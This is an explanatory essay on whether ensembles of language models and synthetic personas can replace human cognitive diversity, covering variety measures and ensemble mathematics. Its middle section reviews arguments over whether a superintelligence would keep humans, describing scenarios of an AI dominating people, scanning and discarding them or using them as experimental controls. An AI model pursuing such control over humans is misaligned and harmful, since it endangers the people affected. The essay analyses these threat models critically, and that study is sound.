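# Whether AI Ensembles and Synthetic Personas Can Substitute for Human Cognitive Diversity

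## What it would mean to substitute for human diversity

Cognitive diversity is variety in how people represent problems, search for answers and make judgments, and in what they value. A jury, a research team or an electorate may decide better than most of its members would alone, because the members notice different things and make different mistakes. Firms and researchers have begun to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, in place of groups of people to brainstorm products, make forecasts and fill in surveys. A firm that replaces a hundred advisers with a hundred runs of one excellent model may get better advice from each run but less variety overall. It is an open question whether mixing models, or instructing one model to answer as many different people, can restore that variety.

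### Differences in thinking and what they are good for

In *Making the Difference* (2007), the social scientist Scott Page distinguishes a perspective, a way of representing the possible solutions, from a heuristic, a method of searching among them. He imagines a cook with a bland soup who reaches for the cumin, smells the curry in the next jar and adds that. The cook's heuristic is to try the neighbouring jar, and the perspective determines which jar that is. If the rack were arranged by colour, the cook might have added cinnamon. People also differ in how they sort the world into categories. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites work in which Native American Menominee children often grouped animals by shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological kind.

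Demographic diversity is variety in the social groups with which people identify, such as gender, ethnicity, religion or profession. Peters (2021), in *Hidden figures*, counts a difference as cognitive only if it bears on the task. A committee of liberals and conservatives is always politically diverse, but it is cognitively diverse only when its members' politics bring different information or a different approach to the task. Demographic and cognitive diversity often go together because people's lives shape how they think, and in Michigan Alumnus' *Office Hours* Page argued that a team without identity diversity "can be only so cognitively diverse". But they don't always go together. In the research that *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* surveys, variety of knowledge and skill generally improves a group's performance, while the results for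 demographic variety are mixed. The distinction matters for synthetic personas because the people who write them often supply demographic facts (an age, a region, an occupation) and rely on the model to turn these into a different way of thinking.

Writers on cognitive diversity claim it has four main benefits: errors that cancel out, a wider search, representation of different interests and values, and protection against problems nobody foresaw.

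Errors cancel when some advisers in a group guess too high and others too low, so the average is closer to the truth than most of the guesses. How much they cancel depends on error correlation, the degree to which two advisers are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. When it is high, adding advisers improves accuracy little. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports experiments that steered some people towards intuitive judgment and others towards analytical judgment. Errors were less correlated between an intuitive and an analytical judge than between two judges of the same kind, and crowds that mixed the two kinds were more accurate. In one experiment, mixed crowds were more accurate than purely analytical ones even though the intuitive judges were individually less accurate.

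A group searches more widely when its members look in different places. In Page's example, two engineers try to speed up an assembly line, one by splitting tasks into smaller ones and the other by changing the order of the tasks. The factory can adopt either change or both, so two ideas yield three options. Programmers have built a similar aim into quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution it finds of each kind, while ordinary optimization keeps only the best one overall.

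Diversity also provides representation, which can make it harder to find solutions. *The Emergence Of Cognitive Diversity In Idea Markets* (2009) reports that Page distinguishes diversity of thinking styles from diversity of preferences, and that he thinks diverse groups solve problems better when their members want much the same thing. People who want different things may argue longer and agree on less. The case for including them is that the decision will affect them and they can say what they stand to lose. A rent increase would not affect a simulated tenant, even if it can produce a tenant's complaint.

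Page explains diversity's value as insurance by comparing a varied workforce to a varied portfolio of shares, in which some do well whatever happens. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) similarly argues that rare views and behaviour can guide adaptation to new situations and help people prepare for unlikely catastrophes. This value is hard to test, since a view that seems useless for current problems may be needed for a future one.

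These benefits are not automatic, and critics dispute some of the larger claims. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued that inclusive democracy tends to find better solutions because it draws on the most cognitive diversity. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects both her argument and the mathematics behind it. Some benefits may not require people to think differently. Peters describes a jury experiment in which white jurors on racially mixed juries raised more new facts about the case and made fewer errors than white jurors on all-white juries. One explanation is that people pay closer attention when they expect disagreement. A machine that copied only the jurors' separate opinions would not reproduce that effect.

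### How a model produces an answer, and where variety can enter

A language model computes how likely each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next one. A user's question, or prompt, is the starting text, and the program writes the answer by repeating these steps.

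Two runs on the same prompt can differ because sampling is random. Most of the other sources of variety are in place before anyone asks a question.

A model's architecture is the design of its neural network. Architectures can differ, but most modern models share the same basic design, the transformer, so competing products may be less varied than they appear.

Different training text also produces a different model. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next word well across a vast body of text. But any one model blends its sources. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that human knowledge is spread across different people, so a birdwatcher asked to invent a fitness product might propose a hiking app that plans routes around migration seasons.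 The birdwatcher's posts may well be in the training text too, but pretraining merges them with everyone else's into one set of probabilities, in which more common ideas outweigh them.

The training seed fixes the random starting values and the order of the data, so two training runs of the same design can differ only in their seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten such runs at each of five model sizes. On two sets of science questions, runs of the same size were about equally accurate but agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of that disagreement is presumably guesswork by weak models, since the largest had only 410 million parameters. Cost keeps such experiments small. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the model family that *PolyPythias* extended, estimated that 25 seeds would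 cost roughly $10 million in computing.

After pretraining, post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Developers commonly start with example answers for the model to imitate, then use ranked answers, and finish with rewards for correct output. Many researchers blame post-training for mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on a few typical answers when many are possible. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the problem further back in *Is Convergence Inevitable*. In the models they examined, answers to open-ended questions were already much alike after the imitation stage. They then gave a pretrained model about a thousand examples to imitate, including a single metaphor that likened time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48 percent of its answers and never to a sandwich. The model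 did use the sandwich metaphor when the examples repeated it five to seven times, so post-training can add variety, though not easily.

Sampling temperature is a setting that, when raised, makes a model choose less likely words more often. The program divides each word's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If the four words in the textbook example were the only candidates, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would lower the chance of "all" from 44 to about 35 percent and raise the chance of "that" from 8 to about 15 percent. It also makes nonsensical words more likely. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give "accordion Tuesday gravel" as an example of how unrestricted random sampling could end a sentence about Paris.

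The last place is the prompt, which can include a synthetic persona, a description of a person with an instruction to answer as that person. The persona changes the text that the model continues, and so changes the probabilities. Deng and colleagues call it a sampling cue, meaning that it steers the model towards material from pretraining that it uses less often, but does not transfer any human ability to it. One of their personas was a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. A model that answers a survey as a persona is a synthetic respondent. A digital twin simulates one real person from detailed records of that person.

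An ensemble is several models, or several runs of one model, whose answers someone combines. Its members may differ in any of these respects.

### Three standards of substitution

Suppose twelve residents advise a town council on a new library, and the council considers replacing them with twelve runs of one model, each with its own persona. The replacement might succeed by any of three standards. It might match the spread of the residents' answers. It might match the benefits of that spread, such as a good average estimate or a warning that only one person would have given. Or it might keep supplying those benefits, year after year, without new human input.

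Suppose the residents and the twelve runs each estimate how many people will come to the library on opening day, and the true number is 1,000. The residents guess between 600 and 1,400, and their average is close to 1,000 because the high and low errors roughly cancel. The twelve runs guess between 1,100 and 1,900. Their range is just as wide, but every guess is too high, perhaps because the training text has more about famous libraries than about small ones. The personas spread the guesses around 1,500 instead of 1,000, and averaging can't cancel errors that are all in the same direction.

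Opinions can go wrong in the same way. The runs might split seven to five over the design, just as the residents did, and the run with a wheelchair user's persona might object to the steps. But a resident who uses a wheelchair might also have said that the bus stops on the wrong side of the road, and a count of votes would not show that this point was missing.

A system can also provide the benefit of diversity without the variety itself. Page notes that a standard engineering problem needs one competent engineer, not a team, and a single accurate model would be enough for such a problem. Doing without new human input is harder. In five years the bus routes will have changed, and the residents will know because they ride the buses. The model's answers will reflect the change only if someone supplies newer text or the system gathers its own observations. The system would also need open-endedness,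 the capacity to keep producing things that are both new and meaningful.

Whether AI can substitute for human diversity matters to the diversity-based ground, the claim that humans deserve protection because their variety is useful to others, including AI systems. This reason for protection is only as strong as the benefits of human variety that machines cannot supply. If machines could supply all of them indefinitely, this ground would give no reason to protect anyone.

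### Measuring variety

The usual measure of spread for numerical answers is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Variance can be high even when much of the human range is missing. For example, a simulated population in which half the people are 20 years old and half are 80 has a very high variance in age but nobody in between. That gap lowers the population's support coverage, which is the share of the range of human traits or answers that it reaches, however rare each trait or answer is.

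Variety is harder to measure in text. The common method uses a separate program to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Texts on similar subjects get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and the average distance over all pairs of answers is used as a score for variety, as in *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025).

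Embeddings are an imperfect measure of ideas because they also respond to topic, format and wording. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) treated similarity above 0.8 as a sign that models converge. In reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) worked out what similarity values are ordinary.

| Pair of texts | Cosine similarity | Source |
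|---|---|---|
| Answers to unrelated prompts | about 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people's advice to eat more fruit, in different words | 0.37 | Deng and colleagues |
| Two metaphors of time as a river that carries leaves | 0.59 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Different ideas in answer to the same prompt | 0.70–0.72 (medians) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both from a model | 0.71 | Deng and colleagues |

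Two people's versions of the same idea can thus look less alike than two different products from a model. Between 20 and 32 percent of the different-idea pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues examined exceeded the 0.8 threshold. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

The alternative is to count distinct ideas. Deng and colleagues sorted fitness products by purpose, need served and physical form, then counted the combinations. On such counts, people were still more diverse than an unprompted model, but the gap was only a third to a half as large as under one embedding measure. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a program to group functionally equivalent answers, then divides the number of groups by the number of answers. Counting has its own weakness, since someone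 has to decide whether a river and an ocean are one idea or two.

How diverse a set of outputs appears can depend on the measure. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of directions over which the embeddings spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), ranking systems by novelty of wording did not always give the same order as ranking them by embeddings.

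Any claim that AI matches human diversity also needs a human sample for comparison, and clean samples are getting harder to collect. Deng and colleagues excluded 22 of their 121 participants for spending more than a tenth of the session on other screens. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced answers to three prompts in a small pilot, but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

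## Arguments that AI would have reason to keep humans for their variety

The diversity-based ground matters most in debates about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Some writers hope that a superintelligence would keep humans alive even if nobody had taught it to care about them, because human variety would help it pursue whatever goals it had. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

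1. Variety is useful to almost any advanced agent.
2. Humans supply variety.
3. Nothing else supplies it as well or as cheaply.
4. So almost any advanced agent has reason to protect humans.

Arguments that variety would be useful to an AI usually rely on the idea of an instrumental goal, one that helps an agent reach almost any other goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists knowledge of the environment, including humans, as one such goal. Even a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible, the field's standard example of a pointless goal, would do better if it understood metals, machinery and possible rivals. But the paper also lists control of the environment, so the same reasoning gives the machine a reason to dominate people as well as study them. An agent can also need knowledge without needing much variety; for example, one good theory of metals may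 be enough for making paperclips.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an intelligence with many conflicting values is more robust because the values keep one another in check. Animals' competing drives work the same way. When a twig cracks, fear can override whatever drive was leading the animal forward, and it runs. But this is variety within a single mind, and Heylighen already finds a rudimentary version of it in language models, since their training text expresses so many human points of view. He also rejects the idea that advanced AI would pursue instrumental goals such as power. His work supports the usefulness of variety but does not suggest that an AI would turn to people for it.

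### Humans as a source of new information

Most versions of the argument treat people as something to learn from. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the idea that learning is compression. For example, the law of gravity replaces a record of every falling apple with one short rule. On this view, simulation is decompression, because the machine unpacks patterns it already has and learns nothing new about the outside world. Patterns it hasn't yet compressed are scarce, since most of the universe is empty space, stars and gas, and life on Earth and human civilization are the largest known source. An AI that makes paperclips would therefore keep humanity intact, in case some human pattern proved useful against a rival it might one day meet, such as an AI bent on making screwdrivers. It would also leave people alone so as not to spoil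 the data.

The post's evidence is that people already behave this way. They protect Nicobar islanders from contact and sterilize Mars probes. But people protect the islanders at least partly for the islanders' own sake, and the argument is supposed to work without that motive.

*AI Needs Us?*, another LessWrong post, argues from the limits of prediction. Physics can predict the first few collisions of billiard balls, but by the ninth a forecaster has to account for the gravity of a person standing beside the table. Human society may be similar, in which case the only way to find out what people will do is to watch them. The post also appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. If no program much shorter than a human life can reproduce it, any model of that life leaves something out.

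Unpredictability is a poor measure of usefulness, though. By Kolmogorov's measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of a novel, and a machine can generate random letters without people. One reader objected that a machine bent on maximal learning would have just as much reason to turn people into computers for calculating pi, since the only way to know more digits is to keep computing them. The post's defender answered that a superintelligence would rather study complex things like humanity, which may be true but assumes that it would value the kind of complexity people have.

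The argument is stronger for rare events. A coarse simulation might predict an economy well for years and then miss a small invention or cultural shift that transforms it. According to the post, a simulation detailed enough to catch such changes might also contain conscious beings, so ending it would kill them. This would restrain only an AI that already cared about conscious beings.

Elon Musk gave a simpler version of this argument when he founded the AI company xAI. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, quotes his hope that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". Alexander replies that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies are usually harmed as a result. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, get rid of the originals, learn the general principles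 of intelligent life from mostly crude simulations, and then move on.

A related argument is that a machine whose only goal was to learn and grow would value people as a source of ideas and feedback, and would rely on them for electricity and spare parts. For both reasons, it would want to prevent nuclear war and engineered plagues. Supporters compare this to the start of farming, when people who had hunted animals began to breed and feed them. Critics reply that farmed animals can be treated badly, as battery hens are. The need for people to supply electricity and parts also has nothing to do with their variety, and it would end once robots could do that work.

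### Living people or records

These arguments differ on what a superintelligence would keep. In an older online discussion, one commenter proposed that many superintelligences, even one that only wanted to make gold atoms, would study their own origins to predict what aliens they might meet, so humans would survive as objects of study. But the commenter expected such machines to preserve their own history and explore it through simulations, and most of that needs only good records. Others in the discussion doubted that this would protect living people for long, because a single generation might yield all the data required and a machine could learn more about possible aliens by studying other AIs or designing new forms of life. The commenter thought the subject would take billions of years to exhaust.

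*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller et al., 2023) is a letter asking a future machine to spare humanity. Most of its reasons have little to do with variety: the machine may be in a test, other powerful agents may punish it, and it would be wise to keep its options open. One offer does bear on variety, which is that humans produced much of the data the machine learned from, and most would gladly produce more in return for a life at least as good as today's. This offer requires living people. The letter also asks a machine determined to kill everyone to at least make sure it can bring them back, and detailed records might be enough for that.

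The insurance version of the argument most clearly requires living people. In an interview on 1 December 2026, reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most, Warning Anyone* (2026), Musk questioned whether digital superintelligence would be resilient enough to stay reliable. He suggested that humans, who cope well with conditions on Earth, could serve as a safeguard if it failed. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist who otherwise expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity, thinks the only realistic way for people to survive a machine devoted to a single task is to serve as caretakers. This is the portfolio argument again, and it depends on people and machines failing for different reasons. A second machine built on quite different principles might provide the same protection.

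| Reason to keep humans | Where it appears | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns that the machine has not yet learned | *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* | Living people, left undisturbed |
| Events that no model predicts | *AI Needs Us?* | Living people under observation |
| Interest to a curious machine | Musk, as quoted by Alexander | Living people at first, perhaps only scans later |
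| Clues about alien civilizations | An older online comment | Mostly records and simulations |
| Fresh training data | Miller | Living people |
| A backup if machines fail | Musk, as reported by IBTimes UK | Living people, though perhaps not many |

Some versions of the argument require living people because people keep doing new things. A complete archive of human thought up to today would be enough for a historian, but it would not include next year's inventions. These versions therefore depend on people being able to keep supplying variety better than any machine could, which is the hardest standard for a substitute to meet.

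### The reply of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to cause human extinction, as they argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* responds to the diversity argument. Even if varied advice helped a superintelligence, they write, it would do better to get that advice from artificial minds, which it could design to be far more diverse than people and take fewer resources to run. They add that few possible futures include a flourishing human civilization. A machine that doesn't care about people could do a vast number of other things, and hardly any of them involve keeping people around.

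Agents with very different goals can need the same means, so counting outcomes does not settle much by itself. Very few possible arrangements of steel and concrete are power stations, but almost any ambitious agent would build power stations because almost every project needs electricity. If human variety were as widely useful as electricity, and as hard to get without humans as electricity is without power stations, agents with all sorts of goals would keep humans. The narrow-target reply therefore works only if there are good substitutes for people.

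Yudkowsky and Soares draw partly on experience with existing AI, where adding a person can make a strong system worse. A person and a chess program together play better than the person alone but worse than the program alone, and doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. These examples are a real difficulty for the view that more variety always helps. But they concern accuracy on familiar kinds of problems, so they tell us less about problems nobody foresaw, where human variety is most valuable according to the insurance argument.

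The other support is a thought experiment in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, also on the book's website. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed building AI with the single goal of finding simple explanations for what it observes. He reasoned that such an AI would find humans fascinating and protect them because they produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied at a 2009 conference that the AI could build huge numbers of devices that turn a short starting number, or seed, into complicated output and then reveal the seed. Each device would provide a puzzling observation and a simple explanation, millions of times faster than any human artist. Schmidhuber himself said in the *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that he expected AIs to lose interest in life once they understood it and to find other AIs more interesting.

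The seed machines are a good argument against the hope that curiosity alone would save people, but a weaker one when an agent wants knowledge for some further purpose. A paperclip maker that worries about a rival needs variety that has something to do with the world, because it can't learn how the rival will behave from a million random seeds.

Edge's *Another Kind Of Diversity* describes a possible substitute for human variety. It suggests placing some AIs in foreign surroundings, such as the surface of the Moon or deep ocean trenches, where they would face fine dust or enormous pressure and teach themselves without human guidance. They might develop concepts that no person has, and their variety would be shaped by real problems rather than drawn from human text. It is unclear whether those concepts would be useful to anyone outside these environments.

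An agent could value variety for its own sake and still have little need of humanity. *Godseed* (2014) imagines a "Darwinian" AI that speeds up evolution to fill the universe with as many kinds of mind and body as possible. Such an agent might keep humans as one kind among many, but it would have no obvious reason to keep eight billion of them.

### Being useful and being well treated

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that usefulness would not protect people's welfare, even if nothing could replace humans. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* they imagine an AI that loves symmetry and happens to regard human bodies as splendid examples of it. The people alive today still wouldn't be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI could clone the best specimen, breed improvements and store the results using few resources. Farmers have done much the same with chickens, which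 remain the most efficient source of eggs. Some modern breeds grow breasts so large that the birds can't walk. Pressure for better treatment comes from people who care about chickens, not from demand for eggs.

The complexity-preservation post's defender addressed this when a reader asked why the machine wouldn't put people to work in "creativity salt mines". The defender replied that interference contaminates the data, much as training a language model on another model's output does. Independent thought may not survive captivity, so a machine that wanted people for their ideas would have some reason to leave them free. That reason does not apply to symmetry or eggs, which don't depend on freedom.

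But this argument offers people little protection. A machine studying how people cope with famine would learn most from a famine. Alexander suggests that it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It could also raise isolated populations on many planets under artificial skies, where people would act naturally because they didn't know they were being watched. Human variety might well be greater then than it is now, since the machine could choose conditions that increase it. The premises give a machine reason to preserve human variety, but the argument needs the further claim that people are most useful when they are free and well to show that it would also have reason to protect them.

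### A superintelligence that asks for dissent

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction but doesn't think this is nearly certain. He wants developers to design superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral, rather than rely on it to discover that people are useful.

A humble agent takes seriously the chance that those who disagree with it are right. Schwitzgebel compares it to a philosophy professor who could out-argue any undergraduate about Kant but still allows that a student may have understood some passage better. A cautious agent takes a small step, waits to see what happens and then reassesses. Caution guards against a problem with agents that bring about whatever outcome they judge best. If one agent in a hundred misjudges an outcome as good and can bring it about alone, the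 other ninety-nine can't prevent the mistake by abstaining. A multilateral agent seeks the approval of others before it acts, without manipulating them.

Dissent is useful in this proposal because an agent can't correct a mistake that nobody points out. But the dissenters don't have to be human. Schwitzgebel says an AI could also consult other superintelligent systems with different designs or goals. He suggests that the professor could stay humble by imagining an expert who disagrees, and that an AI could do the same by imagining another AI with a contrary view. If an imagined critic works as well as a real one, an AI has no particular reason to keep humans in order to stay humble.

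Human approval is harder to replace than human criticism. Another AI might find the flaw in a plan to flood a valley, but it can't consent on behalf of the people who live there. An agent that sought approval because its actions affect others would have to ask those others even if they all thought alike, so this reason for consulting people doesn't depend on their diversity.

Schwitzgebel also mentions a Daoist superintelligence that might view humans as a nature lover views wild animals, and leave them alone. One reader found this dangerous, because people who love wildlife also manage it. The reader thought an AI with that attitude would have almost unlimited licence to experiment on people.

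### The premise that evidence can test

Evidence from today's systems can't settle most of this dispute, because nobody has a superintelligence whose goals they could examine. The claim that variety would be useful to one therefore rests on reasoning about agents in general. Hardly anyone denies that humans supply variety, but whether a superintelligence would treat useful people well depends on its other goals.

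Researchers can test non-substitutability, the premise that nothing else supplies variety as well or with as few resources, by comparing what machines produce with what people produce. The two sides also disagree most directly about this premise. Yudkowsky and Soares think that designed minds would be more varied than human ones, and others claim that teams of AI systems can have all the benefits of diversity. Heylighen thinks that AI cannot gather meaningful new knowledge by itself. He argues that its recent leap came from absorbing what billions of people had learned by dealing with the world over millennia, and that this store is nearly used up. In his view, finding out more takes hypotheses, values and physical contact with things, and works best when many people do it together with the help of AI, robots and instruments. He makes a good case that thinking alone is not enough, but he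 does not show that a group of AIs with their own robots and telescopes couldn't gather new knowledge without people.

The premise is also stricter than necessary. An agent could use people and machines together, so people don't have to be the better source. They only have to add more than the agent could gain from other uses of the resources needed to keep them. Suppose artificial minds alone gave an agent benefits worth 95 units, and artificial minds plus humans gave it 97. The agent would then have reason to keep the humans only if it could gain less than 2 units from other uses of those resources. A fair test would therefore measure what people add to the best available group of machines, as well as which of the two does better alone.

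If a group of today's models matches people at some task in such tests, people are not indispensable for that task. A failure is weaker evidence that people are needed, because later models may still succeed, unless the failure comes from something that better models would share, such as dependence on text that people wrote.

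## What the mathematics of diversity requires

Two claimed benefits of cognitive diversity, errors that cancel and a wider search, rest partly on mathematics. Theorems give exact conditions under which diversity helps, and these conditions are narrower than a slogan like "diversity trumps ability" suggests. The theorems can't settle whether machines could replace people, because that depends on how real people and models behave.

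### The error of a crowd

Suppose two advisers estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and one guesses 90 and the other 130. Their average, 110, is off by 10, so its squared error is 100. Their individual squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. The variance of the two guesses around 110 is 400, and 500 minus 400 is 100. The same subtraction works for any set of guesses:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

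The proof splits each adviser's error into two parts: the difference between the guess and the group's average, and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring their sum and averaging over the advisers gives the variance, plus the group's squared error, plus a cross term. The cross term is a multiple of the average difference between the guesses and their own average, which is always zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) works through the proof for weighted averages. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) applied the idea to committees of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and Page calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem.

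Because a variance is never negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. But the group needn't beat its best member, and here it only ties with the adviser who guessed 90.

Under the identity, adding variety can raise or lower the error of the average, because changing a guess changes both terms on the right. If the second adviser guessed 150 instead of 130, the variance would rise from 400 to 900, and the squared error of the average would rise from 100 to 400. Guesses of 70 and 130 also have a variance of 900, but their average is exactly right. Álvaro Romaniega, in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, quotes a lecture in which Page blamed the madness of crowds on "like-minded individuals who are all incorrect". The identity doesn't support that explanation, since a crowd can be both varied and badly wrong,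 like the twelve runs that all overestimated the library's visitors. As Romaniega acknowledges, Page makes the same point in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warns against choosing a team for its diversity alone.

Krogh and Vedelsby call the variance term ambiguity. They measure it on questions without supplied answers, since it depends only on how much the ensemble's members disagree. Measuring the identity's other term, the average error, requires the correct answers.

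This form of the identity holds only for squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives counterparts for many other ways of scoring mistakes, each with its own way of combining answers. Each counterpart expresses an ensemble's expected error as noise plus average bias plus average variance, minus diversity.

### Correlated advisers

The identity describes one set of guesses after the fact. How much a larger group would help also depends on error correlation. Suppose that n advisers have errors that average zero over many questions, each with variance σ², and that the errors of any two advisers have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors contains n separate variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

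σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

More advisers shrink the second term but leave the first alone. Independent advisers would have an average with variance σ² divided by their number, so one can ask how many independent advisers would do as well as the correlated group. The answer is the effective number:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of 10 advisers | Effective number of 100 advisers | Ceiling for any number |
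|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When the correlation between advisers' errors is 0.8, a hundred advisers are equivalent to only about 1.25 independent ones. Even at 0.1, a million are equivalent to fewer than ten. The correlation between models' errors therefore matters far more than the number of models in an ensemble.

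The same arithmetic gives the value of adding an outsider. Suppose a hundred model runs have errors correlated at 0.8, and one person is as accurate as a single run but makes errors unrelated to the model's. Adding the person raises the effective number from 1.25 to 2.25 under the best weighting, which gives the person's answer about 45 percent of the total weight. In a simple average of all 101 answers, the person's answer gets 1 percent of the weight, and the effective number rises only to about 1.27. A second kind of model with equally unrelated errors would add just as much as the person. If the variance of the person's errors were ten times that of a run, the person would add only 0.1, even with the best weighting.

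### Asking one model many times

When one model answers the same numerical question repeatedly from the same prompt, each answer is the truth plus a bias shared by all the runs plus its own random noise. Suppose the truth is 100 and the model's answers scatter around 110 with a standard deviation of 20. A single run has an expected squared error of 10² + 20², or 500. Averaging a hundred runs reduces this to 10² + 20²/100, or 104. More runs cannot bring the error below 100, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias.

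Separately sampled runs of a model have correlated errors because they share its bias. Each run's noise is independent, but the bias varies from question to question and shifts all the runs in the same direction. If the bias is typically about 10 and the noise about 20, the correlation between runs' errors is 10²/(10² + 20²), or 0.2, and the effective number of independent runs can't exceed 1/0.2, or 5.

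Raising the sampling temperature can make the runs look more independent without making their average better. If it doubled the noise to 40 and left the bias unchanged, the correlation would fall to about 0.06 and the ceiling on the effective number would rise to 17. But a single run would have an expected squared error of 1,700, and 1,700 divided by 17 is the same 100 as before. A higher temperature may also shift the model's average answer, but there is no mathematical reason for it to shift towards the truth.

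Personas have a better chance, since a persona can change the bias itself. Averaging over personas can cancel some of that bias, unless they are all biased in the same direction, as they were in the library example. Whether they are depends on the model and the question, and can't be derived from a theorem.

### Majority votes

The classic result for yes-or-no questions is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right, that all voters are equally reliable, and that their errors are independent. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) divides the theorem into two parts. The first is that a majority vote is more reliable than any single voter, and a larger committee is more reliable than a smaller one. The second is that the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the committee grows. If each voter is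 right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among three voters is right 64.8 percent of the time, and one among 101 voters is right about 98 percent of the time.

Owen, Grofman and Feld proved a version of the theorem for voters of unequal skill. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100 percent if the voters' average chance is above one half, and zero if it is below. Small groups can be exceptions. In one of their examples, three voters are each right 80 percent of the time and two are always wrong, so the average is 48 percent, yet the majority is right 51.2 percent of the time.

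Taking a majority vote over many runs of one model can raise accuracy, leave it unchanged or lower it. A model that answers 60 of a hundred questions correctly on average might have a 60 percent chance of being right on each one, in which case a vote of 101 runs would get about 98 right. If it instead always gets the same 60 right and the same 40 wrong, voting changes nothing. On any question where the model is right less than half the time, extra runs make a wrong result more likely. *Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-network Ensemble* notes that Hansen and Salamon proved a jury theorem for neural networks in 1990, but that its assumptions rarely hold in practice.

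Voters don't have to be fully independent. In 1992, as Pivato recounts, Krishna Ladha showed that the majority in a large group is still almost certain to be right if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Pivato extends this to many other voting rules, provided the average covariance becomes small as the electorate grows. The share of correct votes is an average, so by the formula for correlated advisers, it settles at the voters' average reliability only if the ρ term disappears. If the correlation is positive and fixed, the share keeps fluctuating from question to question, however many people vote, and may sometimes fall below half.

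A large society can meet Ladha's condition if most pairs of voters have little connection to each other. Copies of one model can't meet it, and models trained on much the same text may not. Pivato cites a result by Dietrich and List that if all voters draw on the same few unreliable sources, even a very large electorate is no more reliable than those sources. Shared training text could limit any number of models in this way. The limit also applies to people, who share textbooks and newspapers, but they also have their own observations.

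Kaniovski (2008) proves that when jurors' votes are positively correlated, enlarging the jury can make it less reliable up to a certain size, after which further growth helps. Negative correlation, where one juror tends to be right when another is wrong, makes a jury more reliable than independence would. Pivato also reports an argument by Owen that an indirect vote, such as an electoral college, can be more reliable than a direct one when voters fall into correlated blocs. An ensemble with ninety runs of one model and five each of two others might likewise do better if each model had one vote.

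### The Hong and Page theorem

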